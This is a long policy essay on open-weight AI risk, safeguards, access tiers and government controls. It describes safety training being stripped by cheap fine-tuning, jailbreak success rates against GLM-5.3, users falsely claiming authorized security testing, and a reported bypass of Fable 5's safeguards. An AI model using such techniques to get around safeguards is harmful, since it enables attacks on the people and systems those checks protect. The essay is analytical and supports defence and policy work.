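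This argument for publishing is strong when a model is no better at hacking than the models attackers already have. It is weaker for a model that would be the best hacking tool anyone could download. Attackers can use such a model on the day it appears, while defenders have to find the flaws, write fixes and persuade people to install them. In the meantime, maintainers could use it through a closed service if the developer accepted them as customers.

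A vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update, and discovering that a model can help make a pathogen doesn't by itself protect anyone. Biologists also benefit from open models, but they rarely need one that would guide a novice through making a weapon. The argument for restriction in biology therefore rests less on past harm than on how much damage one successful attack could do and how little the same model could help defenders.

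The ability to generate child abuse images has hardly any defensive use to offset the harm. A single policy for all open-weight models would therefore be too strict for some abilities or too lax for others.

### Does a closed market concentrate power?

Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that people on all sides of the debate over publishing weights have used it to serve themselves and have kept it shallow. Closed developers benefit when free rivals disappear, and cloud companies earn money by hosting open models.

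The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) reports that three providers supply about 88% of the AI services that large American businesses buy through programming interfaces. That figure leaves out companies that run models on their own machines, so it probably overstates the three providers' share of the whole market. The paper's author, who works for the AI company Reflection, argues that open weights would turn a rented service into shared infrastructure.

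Open-weight models can restrain prices even when few customers use them. An essay summarized by daily.dev's *Open weights are quietly closing up* applies the theory of contestable markets, which holds that a dominant company can't charge much more than its costs if a competitor could easily enter. A published model makes entry easy, much as an expired patent lets other companies sell a generic medicine. But patents expire on a known date, and nobody has to publish the next model.

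Some people object that free models will destroy the profits that pay for frontier research. Truth on the Market replies that customers who value the best models will keep paying for them, and that those who leave have decided the extra ability isn't worth the price. This answers the objection as a matter of ordinary competition, but leaves open whether less investment in frontier research would be bad. People who want AI development to slow down might welcome it.

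Publishing also leaves some power with a few rich companies or governments, because they still decide which models to train and whether to publish the next one.

### Is frontier development the more urgent problem?

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that the greatest danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors until nobody can contain them. Today's open-weight models aren't intelligent enough, and can't work alone for long enough, to start that process. Smaller developers couldn't use them for it either, since the research takes an enormous amount of compute. danielms therefore wants governments to stop frontier development, and says this doesn't require a ban on open weights.

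The author discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, so the conclusion suits the employer. The argument about self-improvement is still persuasive, because self-improvement is more likely to start with an unreleased model at a company with hundreds of thousands of chips than with a downloaded model on a rented server.

danielms thinks the gap between open-weight models and the strongest internal ones is probably widening, while Hedlin says the gap with the best closed models is narrowing. Both could be right, because Hedlin is describing models that customers can use and danielms is including models that companies keep to themselves.

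The argument applies much less to hacking, fraud or abuse images, which don't require a model that can improve itself. A halt at the frontier would also make open weights more important. If open-weight developers could continue, they would match today's best public models in roughly half a year, judging by the recent lag, and could then publish abilities that only a few companies had when the halt began. A government that followed danielms's advice would therefore soon need a policy on publication too.

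### What governments have decided

Governments from Brussels to Beijing promote open AI, but Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* finds that they have largely left its risks unaddressed. In 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to monitor the evidence so that it could act later. The agency warned that rivals could use American models to strengthen their armies and intelligence services, but it also expected published weights to improve cooperation with allies and developing countries.

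The Trump administration has been even more permissive in one respect. A June 2026 executive order led to a voluntary system for testing advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three unnamed sources, that the system exempts open-weight models. According to Xinhua, officials could still review an open-weight model later if its abilities increased sharply. The government has not published the framework, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists which models it covers as an unanswered question.

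The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, since open-weight models are the ones that most need testing before release. Open-weight models trail closed ones, so testers will usually have seen a dangerous ability in a closed model already and will know what to look for. They still have to test the open model to know whether it has the same ability.

Washington supports open models without giving them high priority. The Energy Department promotes them through its Genesis Open Models Initiative, but the White House left them off its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in October that the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist over alleged distillation. The response Zhou describes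 combines limits on government purchases, support for American competitors and companies' own technical defenses.

The same month, China proposed controlling exports of 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The rules would cover models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. This suggests that some future releases would need permission, and that Chinese companies could find it easier to sell access than to hand over weights.

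*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, says China's draft export controls would prohibit exports of the core technology for models trained on sensitive national data and for AI agents that serve defense and core government work. The draft was open for public consultation until November 15. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models but isn't doing so. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a possible shift away from China's long-standing openness, with consequences for countries that build on Chinese models.

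The EU's AI Act excuses developers from some documentation duties if they publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source license, unless the model poses systemic risk. This is sensible in principle, but it relies on the Commission to identify dangerous models that fall below the Act's compute threshold. Europe also has few strong open models of its own, and the Centre for Future Generations warns that adopting Chinese ones uncritically would replace one dependency with another.

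### Are developers closing their models?

Some large models were released with open weights in 2026. Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* describes Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, as the largest open-weight model released until then. Mistral followed with Large 4 in October. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* calls Mistral the nearest thing to a frontier open-weight developer outside the United States and China, and counts six national AI projects built at least partly on its models.

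Others have become more cautious. The essay summarized by daily.dev says that Meta has stopped publishing the weights of its newest models and that Alibaba increasingly offers its models only through a paid service. Meta still releases some open-weight models, however. Hedlin points to Muse Glimmer, a recent one small enough to run on a personal device. Safety may explain some of these decisions, but companies also have a commercial reason to charge for their best models and give away smaller ones.

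According to the same essay, Moonshot and Mistral have added restrictive conditions to their licenses. Such terms can protect a developer's income by making large companies pay, but they do little to stop misuse, because a criminal who has the weights can ignore the license. The developer could also lose its exemption in Europe, which applies only if the license lets people freely use, modify and share the model.

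## Can safeguards survive once weights are public?

Most safeguards don't survive the publication of a model's weights. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the developer's filters and cheaply train it to stop refusing requests. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better, because the model never learns the material. But the best evidence comes from small models and from biology, and the method may not work for hacking.

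### Why the usual safeguards come off

Trained refusals are the only safeguards on a closed service that are in the weights. The filters, monitoring and account bans sit outside the model, so people who run a downloaded copy decide whether to run any filters with it.

According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had added protections to GLM-5.3, including systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. A user who runs the model privately can leave out the screening and monitoring, so only the training remains.

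That training is also easy to undo. Teaching a model to refuse changes how it responds to a request but leaves most of its knowledge in place. A little fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small set of examples, can make that knowledge accessible again. *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post by Vonk (2026), gives a rough figure of $1,200 for the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards, which would rent one H100 for ten days at $5 an hour.

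Many attackers don't have to do even this much. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026), a survey with several authors from the British AI Security Institute, reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can weaken safeguards too, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may remove some protection by accident.

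Developers also can't repair a model once its weights are public. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o had made it flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over 3 million times a month.

### How recent open-weight models behave as released

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

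The US government's test of GLM-5.2 had more mixed results. The model refused most of the 30 hacking requests that CAISI sent it with a plainly malicious or unauthorized purpose. Publicly known tricks for getting around refusals didn't help much, and often made the answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack with no stated malicious purpose. The model had learned to refuse people who say they have bad intentions, and hackers have no reason to say so. This probably explains much of SaferAI's result.

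In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI measured only what people could get by asking, with the model's refusals left in place, so it calls the results a lower bound on the ease of misuse.

Z.ai held back the weights of the next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, as Axios reported, but the extra work seems to have achieved little. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Some of the difference may also come from filters that Claude would lose too if Anthropic published its weights.

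Closed models have weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of tricks that work across many kinds of request in models from xAI and Google. But those companies can fix the weaknesses for everyone at once.

Better refusals would still be worth having in open-weight models because they can stop a curious teenager or someone acting on impulse. They do little against a group willing to spend $1,200 or look for a version without them.

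### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous biology. They used harmless specialist knowledge as a stand-in so that they could publish their methods.

Their filter has two stages. They had a language model list telltale terms from about 24,000 specialist documents. A simple program then searched for those terms in every document intended for training, and about 92% of the documents passed. In the second stage, a small AI model trained on nearly 200,000 labeled examples read the rest and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge. They removed those that scored above a set threshold. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, less than 1% of the compute used to train one of their models.

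They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text each, some with filtering and some without. They filtered most of the training data using only the list of terms, which removed about 8% of documents, many of them harmless. For one version, they added the second stage for the final 50 billion tokens, which kept more ordinary science.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on an exam covering the unwanted knowledge. When the possible answers were not shown side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers had first removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. Such guessing is a real problem with this exam, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers saw no loss in the filtered models' performance on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

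The more important test was whether further training could restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of specialist text over 10,000 steps, each an adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of text. The filtered models held up, withstanding more than ten times as much training as models protected by the study's other methods.

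The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which costs less than $200 at $5 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more, but they think the real obstacle is finding good text to train on. The exam and its document collection cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. If they are right, filtering protects best against novices and worst against a government laboratory that already has the experts and documents.

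The protection failed when the researchers supplied the missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well when each question came with a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. A model connected to a search engine could retrieve the missing information itself, if it is online.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search engine could find the document without the model. That is only partly reassuring, because a novice may need help to understand and apply it. But a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may also be bad at searching for it, as people are. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

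### Will filtering work on large models?

Training one of the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP (6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 550 billion tokens). Kimi K2.5 took about 250 times as much. Larger models tend to learn more from each document, so they might learn dangerous capabilities from the few harmful documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

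OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and also cut some biology data sets to about half their size. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. The two did about equally well on biology tests.

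This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything, while half a data set may still be plenty to learn from. It does mean that a developer's claim to have "filtered" its data isn't very informative by itself, and developers rarely publish how much they removed or how they checked the effect. They may also not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and fixing it could mean retraining the model from the start.

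Filtering training data seems to work better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that specialist facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents keeps the facts out of the model. Rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime requires no precise knowledge, and a model may need to see examples of such behavior to recognize and avoid it. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behavior than models trained on unfiltered data.

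### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to protect a model after it has learned something dangerous, so that harmful fine-tuning fails or takes so much work that few people bother. Some methods repeatedly simulate tampering during training and adjust the model to withstand it. "Unlearning" methods try to erase the model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. One of the strongest, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing whenever the subject comes up.

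These methods have done badly when other researchers tested them. Developers often report that their defense withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, testers have consistently undone standard safety training and unlearning within dozens of training steps, and the best tamper-resistant methods within several hundred. At the speed of the *Deep Ignorance* attack, 300 steps would take about half an hour on two chips. The defenses that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

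Fine-tuning on harmless data can be enough to undo a safeguard. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary encyclopedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the models trained on filtered data still lacked the dangerous knowledge. The likely reason is that safeguards added after a model has learned something, such as circuit breaking, hide the knowledge more than they remove it.

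Circuit breaking is a useful addition to filtering because it stopped models from using dangerous information supplied with a question. But none of the defenses in the study, alone or combined, withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied information. Teaching models false biology, which was also tested, showed no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

Tamper-resistant training could improve, since most methods train models against only a narrow range of attacks. For now, a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should assume somebody will remove these protections within a day.

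### Testing the worst version before release

If users can modify a model, tests of the released version may reveal little about how dangerous it could become. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After it was trained not to refuse, it scored above the human experts.

OpenAI built the most dangerous versions of gpt-oss it could before publishing the weights in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking contests.

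The comparison models served as a baseline for what an attacker could already use. They included three open-weight Chinese models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had judged below its "High" danger level. In biology, "High" means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

| | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
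|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Generally the best, often by a small margin |
| Biology, tests run with SecureBio | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Hacking | Worse | Not tested |

Training on biology helped a good deal, partly because the model stopped refusing requests, but the model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Training on hacking made hardly any difference. Neither version of gpt-oss, nor o3, could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

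OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the modified model stayed below "High" in both fields. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the model. They did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training, so the study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the danger. It may also understate what an attacker could do with the model, because the training sets were small and the supporting software was simple. OpenAI also had a conflict of interest, because it was judging the safety of a model it wanted to release.

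This is still far better evidence than a refusal rate, but few developers have produced similar evidence. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. Government testing has a similar gap, since CAISI did not remove GLM-5.2's refusals to test what more the model could do.

Even a good worst-case test goes out of date. The weights stay the same, but attackers get better software to run them with and cheaper ways to train them. If the compute needed for a given improvement falls tenfold a year, a modification that costs $1 million at release will cost $100,000 one year later. A developer should therefore want test results well below the danger level.

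### Releasing a model in parts

A developer can gather more evidence before full publication by letting users run part of a model while keeping the rest on its own computers. It can then watch for unexpected uses and still change its plans. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and that nobody knows how much harder this becomes as the missing part grows. Sending data back and forth for every token also makes the model slow.

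A developer could instead publish an encrypted model that works only on requests the developer has encrypted. Current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, while Mistral Large 4 has a trillion.

Researchers are also developing ways to hide marks in a model's weights and to test whether one model was made from another. These methods could help investigators identify the model used in an attack, but they would not prevent the attack.

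### Biology and hacking need different promises

In biology, a developer can reasonably hope to publish a model that is useful to almost everyone but lacks some dangerous knowledge. This knowledge is specialized, and translators and software firms do not need it. Some biologists do, and they would have to use another model or supply this one with relevant documents. At most, a developer could promise that a novice would need scarce data or expert help to restore the knowledge that had been filtered out.

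In hacking, harmful knowledge is not separate from useful knowledge. A programmer who checks software for flaws needs to understand how an attacker would use them, and much of that understanding comes from ordinary material on programming. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can work when harmful and useful abilities are this closely connected. Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have these tools. A filter strong enough to stop attackers would probably take the tools away from those teams and developers too.

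Even removing every hacking manual from the training data might not be enough. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because of general weaknesses, such as poor use of time, trouble with tools and stopping too early. Developers are working hard to fix these because they also make a model worse at ordinary office work. A model could therefore become much better at hacking without training on anything new about it.

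Refusals are weak protection because they depend on what the user says the work is for. Hackers have got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to be doing authorized security tests. Anthropic could at least compare that claim with what the account did next, but nobody can do that when a model runs on a private machine. In cybersecurity, the main protection therefore has to come from testing the worst the model can do before its weights are published, and delaying publication if the results are bad.

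## Can access be widened while the most dangerous abilities are held back?

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can let almost anyone use the model while reserving its most dangerous abilities for a few. Anthropic and OpenAI already do this for hacking and biology, and selected defenders have used the restricted models to find thousands of software flaws. But users can lose a hosted model at any time. In June 2026, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers.

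### Serving a model without handing it over

In a 2022 paper, the researcher Toby Shevlane described "structured access", an approach between publishing a model and keeping it private. People can send requests to the model but never possess it, so the developer can control what they use it for and whether they can modify or copy it.

The simplest control is a filter that blocks dangerous requests, but a filter alone also blocks many honest users. Suppose a million people use a service and 100 of them are attackers. A filter that catches 99% of the attackers and wrongly blocks 5% of everyone else will stop 99 attackers and about 50,000 honest users. It will block security staff and biologists most often, because their ordinary work looks most like an attacker's. If the developer checks who these people are, it can relax the filter for them and keep it strict for everyone else.

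OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. The standard GPT-5.5 refuses to write an attack that exploits a known software flaw. Verified defenders get a version that will write the attack so that they can test a repair, but won't run it against a live server. A smaller group, which faces stricter checks, can use GPT-5.5-Cyber to run attacks against live servers. GPT-5.5-Cyber refuses fewer requests than GPT-5.5 but is not much more capable. Its users must protect their accounts against phishing, because a criminal who stole one would get the same access.

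An identity check shows who somebody is, but not what they intend or whether they have permission to test a particular server. It still makes lying riskier. Hackers who falsely told Claude they were doing authorized tests could lose their accounts, but if a verified user lies, the company also has a name to give the police.

Anthropic offers one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, is for selected defenders. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, separate AI systems called classifiers checked its requests for signs of hacking, biology and chemistry work, or distillation. If they flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user was told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. But it affected most requests about biology and chemistry.

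Limits like these are fairer when users know about them, because a researcher who doesn't know that a model has been limited may mistake a weak answer for the best available. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported that Anthropic reversed some hidden limits after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

Anthropic also keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including that of business customers, to catch attacks spread over many requests. It says that it won't train models on this data and that it logs every time an employee looks at it. Keeping the data is still a real drawback for a law firm or hospital with confidential files. If monitoring reveals abuse, the developer can close the account or, in a serious case, withdraw the model.

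### Limiting what the model can compute

A filter is meant to stop people from reaching a dangerous ability that remains in the model. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) instead propose reducing what the model can compute for each request. They borrow the principle of least privilege from computer security, which gives users and programs only the access they need for a task. In their design, a monitor assesses the request, a decision rule chooses a privilege level g, and a mechanism inside the model enforces that level.

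The mechanism changes the tables of weights that turn each layer's input into its output. It replaces a table W with the product of two others, B and A, and uses only the first g parts of that product:

W(g) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_gA_g

B₁ is the first column of B, and A₁ is the first row of A. When g is 1, the table can produce only multiples of one pattern. Each extra part adds a pattern the layer can combine with the others, so a higher level can do everything a lower one can. Rauba and colleagues train the model further so that it works at the full level and at randomly chosen lower ones. The operator can change g for each request and restore the full model afterwards.

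They tested the idea on small models. Lowering g in a model with about a billion parameters made it worse at a bracket-matching task, especially the harder versions. In a model with half a billion parameters, lowering g in selected layers suppressed performance in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology together, with no measured loss in other subjects.

This is promising but far from proof that the method would work on a frontier model. Mistral Large 4 has 2,000 times as many parameters as the smaller test model, and a model that does badly on a multiple-choice exam might still be able to help make a weapon. Rauba and colleagues warn that determined prompting or further training might recover a suppressed ability. The method also gives no protection once the weights are public, because anyone who has them can set g to its maximum. On a hosted model, it could be a second barrier when a filter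 fails. Like filtering the training data, it probably suits biology better than hacking.

### Who has been given access

Project Glasswing began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview. The launch partners Anthropic named were mostly large American companies, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated as serious, or about 200 per partner in two months. Nobody has published how many of these flaws the partners would have found with public models, or how many they have fixed.

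Anthropic then added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each must meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect over 100 million people.

OpenAI's cyber program is open to many more people than Anthropic's. It started in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that by the spring, OpenAI was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI says early users of GPT-5.5-Cyber have confirmed serious flaws, but it gave no count when it announced the model, so Anthropic has published better evidence of results.

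Access in biology is narrower, and much of it goes to organizations. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research, in April, but only for qualified customers in the United States (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that eligible organizations anywhere have been able to apply since September 11. A separate program lets vetted organizations use OpenAI's general models for biology if they describe themselves and their planned work (OpenAI, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*). These conditions make sense for dangerous work, but they leave out capable students and independent researchers who have no institution to apply through.

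Anthropic planned a similar program to let a small number of researchers use Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards. The company has continued to limit access to its restricted models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the intermediate version, Mythos 5.1, as available only to "a small set of vetted organizations".

### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government had just begun to set up its role in this system. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order issued on June 2, called for a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models it covered. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they would choose with the government. The order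 barred the use of these provisions to create a compulsory licensing system.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a license before any foreign national, even one of its own employees, could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality at once, so it shut off both models for everyone.

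The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model the company tested could write the same exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but other people can repeat the test.

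On June 26, the government let a small group of American defenders use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on its future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can restore the restrictions if circumstances change or the company breaks these promises.

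The government soon made a similar request of OpenAI, asking it not to release GPT-5.6 beyond a small group of partners. OpenAI released the model to those partners on June 26, and the government approved a general release on July 8. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only, because other companies had seen what happened to Anthropic.

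Officials reportedly completed the unpublished framework in early August. The nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The executive order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, according to Mondaq. In October, Conner, who also wrote the Center's article, said it was also an open question whether developers may share covered models with foreign governments.

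### Depending on one company or one government

A hosted model is safer than a published one because it can be withdrawn, but withdrawing Fable 5 in June did little for safety. If Anthropic's tests were right, attackers could still use Kimi K2.7 to find the flaws that had worried the government. Meanwhile, defenders and everyone who used Fable 5 for unrelated work lost access to it.

The government did have a reason to move quickly. Fable 5 was built on what Anthropic called the strongest hacking model in the world, and officials could not be sure at first how much the Amazon technique would expose. If it had exposed all of the model's hacking abilities, even a few days' delay for hearings could have been dangerous. However, S&P Global (2026) reports that the Commerce Department acted without a review by other agencies, which an official said the law did not require.

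Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both accept that the government may need to block a dangerous model, but they object to the process. The Center wants Congress to create a temporary power to block models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. That seems a good compromise, because officials could act in an emergency but would then have to show evidence. Companies would also be less able to dismiss a real danger as a political dispute.

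Anthropic is developing a draft system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. This system could supply part of the legal test. Its criteria are how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first. An independent body should do the rating, since a developer has an incentive to rate its own failures as minor.

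Users can reduce their dependence by keeping a second supplier, but a second American supplier may not help much. Within two weeks of its order to Anthropic, the US government had also limited the launch of OpenAI's next model. A hospital in Kenya would be safer with an open-weight model on its own machine, even if that model were half a year behind. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American restrictions could help Chinese developers sell their models abroad. If so, controls on hosted models would also push some users toward models that nobody can monitor.

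### Making access fairer

Some AI companies already subsidize access. OpenAI pays the costs of selected developers who use GPT-Rosalind to build early-warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. daily.dev reports that OpenAI's cyber program came with $10 million in credits for defenders. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*, Anthropic has committed up to $100 million in credits and another $4 million for open-source security groups. The open-source money may do more for fairness than its size suggests, because volunteers maintain software that everyone uses, while Apple and Google can pay their own costs.

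Companies can end these gifts at any time. A public program could last longer and choose recipients by need. The June executive order directed American officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The order is a useful precedent for serving small organizations, though it covers only one rich country.

Public computing gives people more independence than credits do, because it lets them train or adapt their own models. Britain has opened a national AI supercomputer in Bristol to researchers, and India rents out chips at a subsidized price. California's public computing cluster, CalCompute, is still a plan. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, calls for a group to design it and report by January 2027, but only if the legislature provides the money.

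A public cluster would need its own safety rules, because even 1,000 H100s running for less than a year could match the compute used to train Kimi K2.5. But the operator would know who was using the chips and could ask about any unusually large job. This would make a public cluster easier to supervise than the same number of chips spread among private owners.

Sharing AI between countries in return for safety promises remains mostly a proposal. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe suggested that a group of states regulate frontier AI together, share its benefits and keep countries outside the group from undermining the rules. He modeled the idea on Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American program that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology under safeguards against military use.

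The rich countries can cut off access to a hosted model if a partner breaks its promise, but the partner may not trust an offer that Washington could cancel with one letter. Chips inside the partner's own borders are a more convincing offer, but harder to take back. Falling costs also weaken the bargain, because a country has less reason to accept conditions for an ability it will soon be able to download. An agreement would therefore have to keep providing something new, such as the latest models or maintenance for data centers.

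Current programs only partly provide for defenders in poorer countries. Glasswing's second group covered more than 15 countries, and Anthropic said it intended to reach many more. OpenAI accepts individual defenders who pass its checks. Neither company announced places reserved for poorer countries. Admitting each country's national cyber response team would be a simple improvement, because the team could check software for hospitals and banks too small to apply themselves. The team would need training and money as well as access.

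### Does selection favor large firms in rich countries?

So far, access to restricted models has favored American organizations, especially large ones. The named Glasswing launch partners were nearly all large American companies, GPT-Rosalind was available only in the United States at first, and American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 before anyone else. Choosing partners whose failure could affect 100 million people is a sensible way to protect the most people quickly, but it favors organizations that are already large. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's roughly 200 partners are at most a tenth of one percent of that number.

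Some defenders can benefit from the model without using it themselves. When the maintainers of a widely used program use it to repair a flaw, a clinic in Malawi that runs the program gets the repair free with its next update. If an access program has a hundred places, giving them to maintainers of shared software could therefore protect more poor people than dividing them evenly among countries.

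Selection by reach doesn't help with software that only one country uses. If a local firm wrote a clinic's records system, the large partners are unlikely to check it. A clinic may also be unable to install updates because its machines are too old or nobody on the staff knows how. In biology, an American laboratory with early access may develop a new drug, but it doesn't have to sell it cheaply. Selection by reach works well for shared software, but elsewhere it should be combined with selection by need.

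Identity checks can add to the unfairness if they rely on documents or company records that honest people in poorer countries often lack. Rauba and colleagues also warn that precise control over a model's abilities could lead to discriminatory tiers of access. A developer could reduce that risk by publishing its criteria and the share of applicants it accepts from each country, and by letting someone outside the company hear appeals.

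### What is left to control when open-weight models catch up?

Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones after about half a year, so no single restriction protects for long. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. OpenAI also says that advanced hacking skills are unlikely to stay with a few American laboratories for long.

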